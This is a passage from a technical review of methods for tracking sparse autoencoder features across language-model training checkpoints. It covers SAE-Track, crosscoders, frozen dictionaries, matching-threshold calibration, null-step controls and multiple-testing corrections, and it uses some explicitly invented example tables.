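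### Dictionaries trained in sequence

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track, which avoids the matching step by starting each checkpoint's SAE from the finished SAE for the previous checkpoint. Feature 500 at one checkpoint is therefore by definition the successor of feature 500 at the previous one.

The justification is that activations change only slightly with each training step. Suppose the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, never exceeds size G. Suppose also that changing the weights by some amount changes the activations by at most L times that amount. With learning rate η, one step then changes an activation by at most η · L · G. If this bound is small, the old dictionary should need only minor adjustments.

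The argument applies to single steps, but saved checkpoints can be many steps apart. Over the 1,000 steps between two later Pythia checkpoints, the bound is a thousand times larger. In one run on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Xu and colleagues used every early checkpoint but only every fifth one later, when features were changing more slowly. They trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each, so the later SAEs took much less compute to train.

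The resulting histories are smoother, but part of that smoothness comes from the method, because a shared starting point can itself make features more alike. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that when two SAEs started from different random weights, about 20% of their features had a close counterpart in the other (a cosine above 0.9). The figure rose to 30% when both started from the same random weights but were trained on the data in a different order. Starting from a finished dictionary instead of random weights probably has a stronger effect.

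#### How features form

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which are active mainly on one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which are active on a range of related text. One concept-level feature responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()". In a sample of 256 features, they found three patterns over training: some token-level features kept their meaning throughout, some features shifted from one meaning to another, and others began as noise and gradually came to respond to a coherent group of tokens.

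To measure formation more objectively, they took the 25 tokens (with their contexts) on which a feature was most active at the final checkpoint, then went back and compared the activations of those same tokens at every earlier checkpoint t:

M(t) = average similarity among the feature's top tokens − average similarity among random tokens

Similarity here is the cosine between two activations. If the top tokens have an average similarity of 0.7 and random tokens 0.3, M is the difference, 0.4. M rose gradually for most features. Token-level features scored highly from the start, while concept-level features typically started low, climbed and then levelled off.

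Even with random weights, a model gives every occurrence of "century" the same starting vector, so the activations for that word are likely to be similar. The high early scores therefore do not mean that the model had learned such words. Concept-level features are better evidence of learning, because the activations for different words have to become more similar.

This version of the measure follows a fixed set of tokens through the model's own activations, so it does not depend on the earlier SAEs and avoids the problem of matching dictionaries. Xu and colleagues also computed the measure from the SAE's sparse codes, with similar results. However, it can only trace features that exist at the end of training, just as Hopcroft and colleagues could only trace communities that still existed in 2001. It would miss a concept that formed and later disappeared.

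The measure can also fail when all activations become alike. This happened early in the training of a small GPT-2 model, when even random tokens had a similarity close to 1. A feature's own tokens could hardly score higher, so M fell to nearly zero. A tracker that relied on M alone could have recorded many feature deaths, followed by many births.

#### Features that drift

Xu and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder direction during training with its final direction. Most directions changed substantially, and many kept changing after the feature's meaning had stabilized.

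Early features might fill up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones, so the researchers also ran the method in reverse, from the final checkpoint to the first. The overall curves for formation and drift looked much the same. The general pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the forward order, but an individual feature may still have different ancestors in the two runs.

Xu and colleagues call strict tracking of individual features across checkpoints impractical because features can merge or change meaning, checkpoints can be too far apart, and two SAEs can pick out different features even from the same activations. They therefore describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics.

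In one case from SAE-Track, a feature was active at the first checkpoint on the word "firm" in both "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the last checkpoint, its strongest examples all involved companies. SAE-Track treats this as one feature because its index number never changed. It could equally be a contraction, in which a broad feature lost half its members, or the birth of a new concept, "company", replacing a feature that had only tracked a word.

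### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this design because separate SAEs number their features differently, and matching features between them is error-prone. It credits the design to Lindsey and colleagues (2024) and to Ge and colleagues.

In its standard form, a crosscoder extends the SAE equations. For a given token, let xᵗ be the activation at checkpoint t. The encoder reads the activations from all checkpoints together and computes one strength for each feature i:

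fᵢ = ReLU(Σₜ eᵢᵗ · xᵗ + cᵢ)

The decoder has a separate direction dᵢᵗ for each feature at each checkpoint, and rebuilds each activation from the shared strengths:

x̂ᵗ = bᵗ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᵗ

Training minimises the reconstruction errors at all checkpoints plus a penalty on active features:

loss = Σₜ ‖xᵗ − x̂ᵗ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ · Σₜ ‖dᵢᵗ‖

The length of the decoder direction, ‖dᵢᵗ‖, shows how much a feature contributes at each checkpoint. If the length is 0, then 0.2, then 1 at three checkpoints, the feature apparently formed between the first and the third. The penalty supports this interpretation because every nonzero length adds to it. A feature still counts as the same one if its direction rotates between checkpoints.

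The standard crosscoder uses one strength per token for all checkpoints, so it assumes that a concept has the same firing pattern wherever it exists. If a feature gradually moved from "iy" to "do it yourself", a crosscoder would probably represent it as one feature fading while another grew. The version in *Learning to Read Out* also lets a feature's active tokens change between checkpoints.

Crosscoders also work less well when checkpoints are far apart. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained them on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from models including Pythia. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2. When much more training separated the checkpoints, the increase was about 0.35, and more of the features were dead. A feature that exists at only one end of a long interval may therefore be harder to recover.

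### One frozen dictionary

The easiest approach is to train one SAE, or download an existing one, and apply it unchanged to every checkpoint. Each feature keeps its number, encoder and direction, so it counts as the same feature throughout. However, the SAE may not describe the model well at every checkpoint.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tested this during fine-tuning. He trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained for conversation, on four tasks, including logical inference, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. After every 400 training examples (except on the fourth task, which had only 50), he compared the model with its original state by the cosine between their activations and by the cosine between the sparse codes that a frozen SAE computed from those activations.

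The table gives his results for the logical inference task, using the largest dictionary (262,144 features).

| Training examples | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: sparse codes | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: sparse codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.997 | 0.909 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 1,200 | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The activations hardly changed direction, but the sparse codes changed a great deal, especially in the later layer. Chopra concludes that comparing whole activations hides changes that fine-tuning makes to parts of the representation.

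An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be right. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine between the two is 100 / 101, or about 0.99. If the first number is always 10, an SAE can treat it as a constant and use its features only for the other two. The sparse code then changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine between the codes is 0. An SAE's threshold can exaggerate small changes further, because a slight drop in strength can switch a feature off.

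Chopra correctly argues that, since the SAE is frozen, any change in its output must reflect a real change in the model. But the output alone doesn't show what kind of change occurred. If fine-tuning has moved a concept to a slightly different direction, a frozen feature will weaken even though the concept is as strong as before. Under this rule the feature would count as contracting or dying, while under the other rules it might count as continuing and drifting. The rule also misses new concepts, as in OpenAI's study of GPT-4o.

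### How the rules compare with community tracking

The first three rules resemble the three families of community-tracking methods. This is an inference from how the methods work, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Stecher and colleagues make the comparison.

| Rule | What makes two features the same | Closest family | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Similar firing patterns or directions | Instant-optimal | Births and deaths caused by retraining the SAE |
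| Each SAE started from the last | The same number in the list | Temporal trade-off | A new meaning under an old number |
| One crosscoder | The same number and shared strengths | Cross-time | A gradual change recorded as a death and a birth |
| One frozen dictionary | The same number and fixed weights | None | New concepts missed, drifting ones recorded as fading |

The match is closest for separate SAEs, which follow the same detect-then-match procedure as instant-optimal methods.

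Unlike the temporal trade-off methods, SAE-Track has no explicit penalty for departing from the past. The past affects each dictionary only through its starting point, and the amount of further training determines how far the dictionary can move from there. With little training, old features are likely to stay in the dictionary after the model has stopped using them, and new ones are likely to appear late. If so, a reverse run would have the opposite bias, because features from the end of training would linger as the method worked backwards. Running SAE-Track in both directions could then give an earliest and a latest date for a feature's birth, though Xu and colleagues did not use their reverse run in this way.

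Crosscoders, like cross-time methods, need the whole training history in advance, so they are better suited to studying a finished run than to monitoring one in progress. SAE-Track and separate SAEs can process checkpoints as they arrive.

### When firing pattern and direction disagree

All four rules compare firing patterns, directions or both, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about whether features match. A model whose activations have only two numbers and a sample of four tokens are enough to illustrate this.

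| Token | Activation at checkpoint 1 | Activation at checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Lyon | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| sodium | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| zinc | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

At checkpoint 1, an SAE finds feature A, "French cities", with direction (1, 0). At checkpoint 2, it finds feature B, "French cities", with direction (0, 1), and feature C, "metals", with direction (1, 0).

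A and B have identical firing patterns (correlation 1), but their directions are at right angles. A and C have the same direction but fire on different tokens (correlation −0.82). If firing patterns determine identity, A continues as B, and "metals" is born at checkpoint 2. If directions determine identity, A continues as C, and "French cities" is born at checkpoint 2. Matching by direction gives both concepts the wrong date, because the model already represented French cities at checkpoint 1 and did not yet represent metals.

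Suvorikova and colleagues proved that similarity in direction and similarity in firing pattern can disagree completely, even for SAEs of the same model with perfect reconstructions. In their first example, all activations lie along one line, and one feature represents the weak activations while another represents the strong ones. These features have the same direction but different firing patterns. In their second example, two directions always occur together in equal strength, and each has its own feature, so the features fire identically despite having different directions.

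Features at different checkpoints can also differ because training changes both the activations that earlier layers produce and how later layers use them. If earlier layers start to represent a concept along a new direction and later layers adapt to it, the model's behaviour can stay the same. Comparing directions across checkpoints assumes that this has not happened.

The evidence suggests that a feature's firing pattern usually settles before its direction does. Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models. The firing patterns had largely settled by step 1,000 of 143,000, but the directions kept changing throughout training. When the researchers restored the features' step-1,000 directions in the final model, its predictions became slightly worse than when they removed the features altogether. In the smaller model, the loss rose by 0.96 with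 the old directions and by 0.90 with the features removed. In the larger model, it rose by 0.61 and 0.52 respectively.

Part of this result comes from how Stecher and colleagues chose the features. They counted a feature as long-lived only if its firing pattern kept matching, which excluded features with unstable patterns, but they had no such requirement for directions. The drift that Xu and colleagues observed is useful additional evidence because their method has the opposite bias. They started each SAE from the previous SAE's directions, which should have made directions look more stable than they were, but the directions still drifted after the features had acquired their meanings.

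Firing patterns also have a weakness, because they depend on the choice of text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the same five SAEs of a tiny model on stories about animals and stories about families, and found that the SAEs differed about 2.6% more on the family stories. Three larger models showed no clear difference between the topics. The effect could be much greater for a rare concept such as evaluation awareness, whose feature may not fire at all on ordinary text.

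A third kind of similarity compares what features do. Let F be the part of the model that turns an activation a into predictions, and let hⱼ be the strength and dⱼ the direction of feature j. Removing the feature changes the predictions by:

eⱼ = F(a − hⱼdⱼ) − F(a)

Suvorikova and colleagues call two features causally similar if removing them changes the predictions in similar ways on the same inputs. When the rest of the model is linear, this similarity is the similarity of their firing patterns (without subtracting averages) multiplied by the cosine between their directions' effects on the predictions. Features that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even if they push the predictions the same way. Two almost parallel directions can have opposite effects if the part they share doesn't affect the predictions. Using this measure across checkpoints would need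 further care, because the rest of the model also changes during training.

The best way to match features across checkpoints depends on the purpose. A feature's firing pattern is a better guide than its direction to when a model began to distinguish tests from ordinary use, provided the sample includes both. A developer who wants to monitor a concept during training also has to track its direction, because a probe from an early checkpoint could stop working as the direction drifts, even though the model still represents the concept.

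## Setting the matching threshold

If the matching threshold is too high, the tracker fails to match features that persist between checkpoints, and records each one as a death at the earlier checkpoint and a birth at the later one. If the threshold is too low, the tracker matches a feature that has disappeared to whichever later feature resembles it most, and misses that one has replaced the other.

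False births can easily outnumber real ones, because real births between neighbouring checkpoints are probably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictionary has 5,000 live features and that retraining the SAE makes 20% of them lose their match, even though the model still has them. The tracker then reports about 1,000 births. If ten are real, only about 1% of the reported births are correct. For half of them to be correct, retraining would have to break no more than about ten matches in 5,000, or 0.2%.

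Choosing a threshold therefore starts with measuring how many matches break when the model has not changed at all.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features under the strict encoder-and-decoder test with a threshold of 0.7. For two SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

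The table shows the share of features that a tracker with a threshold of 0.7 would report as births in an unchanged model, based on this result and two later ones.

| Model | Difference between the SAEs | Features without a match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Random seed | 58% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | Random seed | 70% | Paulo and Belrose |
| GPT-2 | Random seed | 25% | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* |
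| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU SAE | 50 or 500 million training tokens | 53% | *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAE | 50 or 500 million training tokens | 71% | *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* |

The GPT-2 figure is lower partly because it comes from a rule that compares only decoder directions. The SAEs in the Gemma rows also differ in how much data they were trained on, so those rows overstate the effect of retraining with a fixed recipe.

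Lowering the threshold would not recover most of these features. Paulo and Belrose found that matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one whose members were largely unrelated. In one pair with a similarity of 0.10, the first feature was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and the second on characters inside longer words. A language model given a description of the first feature could tell where it was active with a score of 0.865, where guessing gives 0.5, so the feature was not noise. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

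A low threshold also accepts bad matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. One pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 linked a feature for medical words, especially about cancer, with a feature for mathematical expressions and code, even though the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the match. For the BatchTopK SAEs, the two pairings agreed on 67% of features at 5 million tokens, but only 2% also reached a cosine of 0.7.

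These results matter for the separate-SAE method of Stecher and colleagues, who trained each SAE for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or about 256,000 samples. They also ran a control with more samples and steps. Their rule compares firing patterns, so the percentages above don't carry over directly. Still, because the SAEs had so little training, there is reason to measure how many matches a threshold of 0.5 would miss in an unchanged model.

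### Which features fail to reappear

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in a new run. The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs and about 10% in at most 5%. The share of unstable features fell with more training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

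Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. A feature "born" at a new checkpoint may therefore be a new description of a region that the model was already using.

Unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them made little difference to the model's predictions. That is reassuring for most uses of SAEs, but less so for finding rare concepts such as evaluation awareness.

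Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, replied that much better agreement is possible with suitable SAEs and training. Their average absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing was about 0.80 on language-model activations. Many matches can fail even with that average. For example, if 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of features would miss a threshold of 0.7.

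The type of SAE also affects how many features are stable. In the GPT-2 study, 81% of features in SAEs with a sparsity penalty were stable and almost none were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for SAEs that kept a fixed 64 features active. The researchers also pooled features from many runs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. Its features remained mostly stable, and it explained almost as much variation as a normal SAE. A tracker could use this kind of SAE at each checkpoint, but building each one would require training several others first.

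The rate of broken matches probably changes during training. In tests on artificial data with known features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with twice as many features as the data contained. Each SAE recovered the true features well (an average cosine of 0.95), but two SAEs agreed less with each other (0.77), because several learned features could stand for the same true one. When the data had ten times as many features as the SAE, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Early in training, a model may have fewer concepts than a large dictionary has features, and later it may have more. The GPT-2 study also found that the stable share collapsed in a model with random weights. A threshold calibrated on the final model could therefore produce many false births at the earliest checkpoints.

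### The null-step control

SAE-Track starts each SAE from the previous one but still trains it further at every checkpoint, and that training can move its features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for the anonymous paper *Retraining Is the Confound*, measures this movement. The control retrains the base model's SAE with the usual recipe, but on activations from the same frozen model, so any drift must come from retraining.

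The researchers applied this to a small public language model and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They followed five fine-tuning runs, one supervised and four with reinforcement learning, including one with shuffled labels. They trained SAEs at layers 6, 12, 18 and 23. At each layer, they repeated the null step with up to 12 other seeds and ran chains of seven null steps with three seeds.

At layer 18, retraining alone accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift in JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned activation threshold. After a correction for dead features, the share was 91.3%. Drift is measured as 1 minus the average cosine between a feature's successive directions. For example, if the cosine was 0.80 during fine-tuning and 0.81 with a frozen model, the drift would be 0.20 and 0.19, and retraining would account for 95% of it.

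The researchers state several limits:

- They do not interpret the layer 23 results, because none of their SAEs reconstructed that layer acceptably.
- They repeated the SAE training with different seeds, but not the fine-tuning, so all the real chains follow the same sequence of checkpoints.
- They excluded an earlier set of BatchTopK results because a training fault had left the SAEs' threshold unable to learn.

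We also learn little about individual features from an average share, because most could have stayed the same while a few changed a great deal. Retraining the SAE probably explains less of the drift in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because pretraining changes the model far more, especially at the start. It should also explain less when checkpoints are further apart, because the model changes more while the SAE is still retrained only once.

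The control weakens Xu and colleagues' evidence that decoder directions settle only late in training. They compared each direction with its final state, but even in a frozen model, a direction would tend to approach its final state as fewer retrainings remained, so it would appear to settle late. Null steps on a few Pythia checkpoints would show how much of the drift this explains. A similar check would also help with Stecher and colleagues' experiment, which put early directions back into the final model. Inserting directions from a second SAE of the final model would show how much damage comes from changing the dictionary alone.

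### Good reconstruction does not mean reproducible features

Two workshop papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning found that an SAE can stop getting better at reconstructing activations, a common measure of its quality, long before its features are reproducible. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when features from different seeds were no more alike than random directions. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. With enough training, feature similarity between SAEs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

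The random level is a null baseline for direction, and Liu derives it from the geometry of random vectors. A standard approximation for the best cosine between one random direction and n others in d dimensions is:

best chance cosine ≈ √(2 ln n / d)

Among 32,768 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.20. A match at 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to occur by chance. Learned directions may still resemble each other more than random ones do, because they are concentrated in the parts of the space that activations use.

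Some training recipes revive dead features by resetting their weights. Liu also found that this raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Calibrating a tracker at epoch 10 would have made its matches seem far more reliable than they were.

The other workshop paper, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reports that with limited training on stored activations, the similarity between seeds could stay within 1.5% of the random level even when reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training made the directions agree more closely, but agreement in firing patterns and effects lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting all of these alongside reconstruction.

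Other common quality scores are no more reliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights. In two comparisons, the best of these versions explained 12–13% less variation than normal SAEs, but came within about 2–4% of them at detecting a chosen concept with a single feature.

### Tracking without retraining

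A frozen dictionary has no retraining noise, so an unchanged model gives identical sparse codes on identical text, and the null baseline is a perfect match. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used this method and found that the Jaccard overlap between the active features before and during reinforcement learning fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. The paper calls this a turnover of about 28%, but the turnover formula for communities gives about 17% for sets of constant size. The Jaccard figure is higher because the union includes both the old feature and its replacement. The SAE left just over half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed many changes.

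Crosscoders also avoid the matching step, but they can still produce false differences. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. As a null baseline, they trained crosscoders on two copies of the original model. When the copies' activations were identical, none of the 12 training runs produced features specific to either copy. When the copies processed different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many copy-specific features as the real comparison had produced model-specific ones. Many of these false features reappeared with new seeds, so reproducibility alone does not show that a difference is real. At a minimum, both checkpoints need to process the same text.

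### Calibrating the threshold

No study covered here carries out a full calibration for features across pretraining. The procedure below combines the controls already described with standard statistics.

1. Fix the similarity measure, the SAE recipe and the text sample in advance. The sample needs enough examples of any rare concept of interest.
2. Measure the no-change case. Keep the model at one checkpoint and train another SAE exactly as the tracker would for the next checkpoint, then match the two dictionaries. Repeat this with several seeds, and at early, middle and late checkpoints.
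3. Measure the chance case. Shuffle each later feature's strengths across tokens, which preserves how often it is active but not what it is active on. Record the best similarity that each earlier feature finds among all the shuffled ones.
4. Choose the acceptable error rates before looking at the real comparison, and find a threshold that satisfies both.

Shuffling is a lenient test because a feature that dies is more likely to match a related feature than a random one. A stricter test would take features with a known counterpart, delete that counterpart from the later dictionary, and record the similarity of the next-best match.

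The invented results below show what the fourth step might look like, with a target of at most 1% for each error.

| Threshold | No-change case: features without a match | Chance case: features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0% |

None of these thresholds meets both targets. Among 5,000 features, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 only reduces false births from 1,000 to 600, because many unmatched features have no similar partner. The two groups of pairs that Paulo and Belrose found suggest that real results could be similar.

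The remedy is to use several SAEs at each checkpoint, much as Hopcroft and colleagues used repeated clusterings. Suppose a researcher takes the features of one SAE at the later checkpoint and compares them with K further SAEs at each of the two checkpoints. A feature counts as born only if it has a match in all K at the later checkpoint and in none at the earlier one. If the model has not changed, and the feature reappears in each new SAE with probability p, the chance of a false birth is:

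pᴷ × (1 − p)ᴷ

The probability of a false birth is highest when p is 0.5. With K = 5 it is at most about 0.1%, or about five expected false births among 5,000 features. With K = 8, the expected number is below 0.1. The test requires extra training and misses some real births. With K = 5, a new feature that reappears in 95% of runs passes the later-checkpoint test 77% of the time, but one that reappears in half of them passes only 3% of the time. The test would therefore tend to date weakly formed concepts late. Requiring new features to survive for several checkpoints also removes false births.

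### Correcting for thousands of tests

Tracking 5,000 features across 30 intervals between checkpoints requires 150,000 tests. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would produce about 1,500 false births. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For an overall chance of 5%, each test could have only about a 0.00003% chance of a false alarm.

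A less severe option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false births among those reported. Each candidate first needs a p-value, which here is the share of no-change comparisons that look at least as much like a birth. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × q

The correction accepts that candidate and all those above it. With q set to 10%, about one in ten reported births should be false on average. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used this correction to test the effects of removing SAE features.

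The method needs a large null sample. Accepting ten births among 150,000 tests at q = 10% requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0000067. Measuring a p-value that small takes about 150,000 no-change comparisons, or thirty null runs of 5,000 features each. Pooling these comparisons assumes that all features are equally easy to match. Rare features are less stable, so it would be safer to compare them with other rare features. Tests at successive checkpoints are not independent because they share a dictionary, so a researcher should check the error rate on held-out null runs.

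*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate with "knockoffs", artificial copies of features that keep their correlations with one another but have no additional link to the outcome. A feature passes if it is clearly more informative than its copy. Among 512 highly active features in a small Pythia model, 129 passed as relevant to sentiment at a target rate of 10%, so about 13 could be false. The guarantee relies on modelling the features' strengths with a normal distribution, which fits poorly because most of the values are zero.

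A researcher who wants to date one concept can run far fewer tests by choosing its feature in advance. Thirty intervals then require thirty tests, which raises the Bonferroni limit to about 0.17% per test. The correction holds only if the choice does not depend on when the feature seemed to appear.

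## Birth: when a feature has formed

Features seldom appear all at once. A feature may fire weakly on a few tokens for thousands of steps before it affects the model's predictions, so its date of birth depends on what counts as having formed. Researchers can choose among five criteria:

- First firing: the feature is active on some relevant input.
- No predecessor: the feature matches nothing at the previous checkpoint. This is the usual rule in community tracking.
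- Decoder norm: the length of the feature's decoder direction in a crosscoder passes a chosen level.
- Probe: a probe trained on the checkpoint's activations detects the concept with a chosen accuracy.
- Effect: removing the feature changes the model's output by a chosen amount.

The invented figures below follow one feature through early training.

| Step | Tokens on which it fires (of 20,000) | Best correlation with a feature at the previous checkpoint | Decoder norm | Probe accuracy | Effect of removal |
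|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | – | 0.05 | 65% | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0 | – | 0.05 | 81% | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 86% | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 92% | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | 210 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 95% | 0.04 |
| 8,000 | 240 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 96% | 0.30 |

Suppose the required levels are one token, a correlation of 0.5, a norm of 0.5, an accuracy of 80% and an effect of 0.1. The feature's birth is then at step 512 by the probe, step 1,000 by first firing, step 4,000 by decoder norm and step 8,000 by effect. Under the predecessor rule, the surviving lineage starts at step 2,000, because the faint version at step 1,000 is too different to match and counts as a separate feature that died. If the required norm is 0.3 and the required accuracy is 90%, the decoder-norm and probe dates both move to step 2,000, matching the lineage date.

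### Most features form around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues dated features by decoder norm. They trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, using all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of training. The dictionary for the 160-million-parameter model had 98,304 features and the one for the 6.9-billion-parameter model had 32,768. Both used activations from a middle layer.

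Most features followed one of two courses. Some existed from the start, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. The others, which the researchers call emergent features, began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Some formed quickly and others gradually, and a few appeared only late in training.

The model's loss falls quickly before step 1,000, although few features have formed by then. Ge and colleagues attribute this fall to the model learning how often each token occurs and how often it follows every other token. They compared the model's predictions with these frequencies in 10 million tokens of text and found that the differences shrank rapidly in early training, while the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using the frequencies alone. A steep fall in the loss is therefore weak evidence that features are forming.

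Emergent features also changed direction around step 1,000. A feature's direction before that point was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, while later changes were more gradual. The model may have reorganised concepts it already had, but we would also expect this result if the features did not exist before step 1,000. The crosscoder's design leaves absent features with a small positive norm, and the direction of such a small vector may mean very little. Two random directions in the smaller model's 768 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04.

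A norm above zero is not enough to show that a feature has formed. When Ge and colleagues measured how long features last, they counted a feature as present only where its norm exceeded 0.3.

They also tested whether the norm tracks how clearly the model represents a feature. For a smaller crosscoder with 6,144 features, they trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a given feature was active. The correlation between a probe's error and the feature's decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. Probe error therefore usually falls as the norm rises, but the two can still cross their thresholds at different points in training. The check is not fully independent, because the crosscoder supplied the labels for the probes.

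#### Do complex features form later?

In the larger model, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three kinds of feature. Previous-token features, which respond to the token just before the current one, arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a token that has occurred earlier in the text and help the model predict the same continuation, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that fire densely in one specific context.

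For a broader test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). Complexity had a correlation of 0.309 with the time at which a feature peaked, so it accounts for about 10% of the variation in peak time. With only 100 features, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.12 to 0.48. A feature that peaks late may also have formed much earlier. Rarity could explain part of the correlation, since complex themes appear less often in training data than common words.

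### When a feature starts to matter

A feature can exist without contributing to a given task. Ge and colleagues examined this with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first. Features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of that phrase, formed later, and several of them were the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of features destroyed the model's performance on this task.

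*Crosscoding Through Time* makes effect the main criterion. Its method starts by choosing checkpoints at which the model seems to change. The researchers plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints, then picked points around the largest shifts. They name checkpoints by the number of tokens the model has read:

- Pythia 1B: 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion.
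- OLMo 1B: 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion.
- BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model: 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion.

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This period includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in two other Pythia models.

Each crosscoder had 16,384 features, and the researchers measured how much each feature helps the model choose the right verb. For a sentence x, the score is:

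m(x) = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The indirect effect of feature i at checkpoint c is the change in this score when the feature's strength is set to zero:

IEᵢᶜ = m(x without feature i) − m(x)

A positive value means that the feature was helping. Because removing every feature in turn would take too long, the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. The Relative Indirect Effect then gives each checkpoint's share of the total:

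RelIEᵢᶜ = |IEᵢᶜ| / Σₖ |IEᵢᵏ|

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, its shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 give the same shares, so shares don't measure the size of an effect. The researchers partly compensated by selecting the features with the largest effects before computing shares. Shares also omit the sign. A feature with effects of −0.6 and 0.6 has a share of 0.5 at both checkpoints, although it first hindered the model and later helped it. A researcher would need the original values as well as the shares to date a birth by effect.

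The table gives the shares for four features of Pythia 1B.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The letters "man", often as a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

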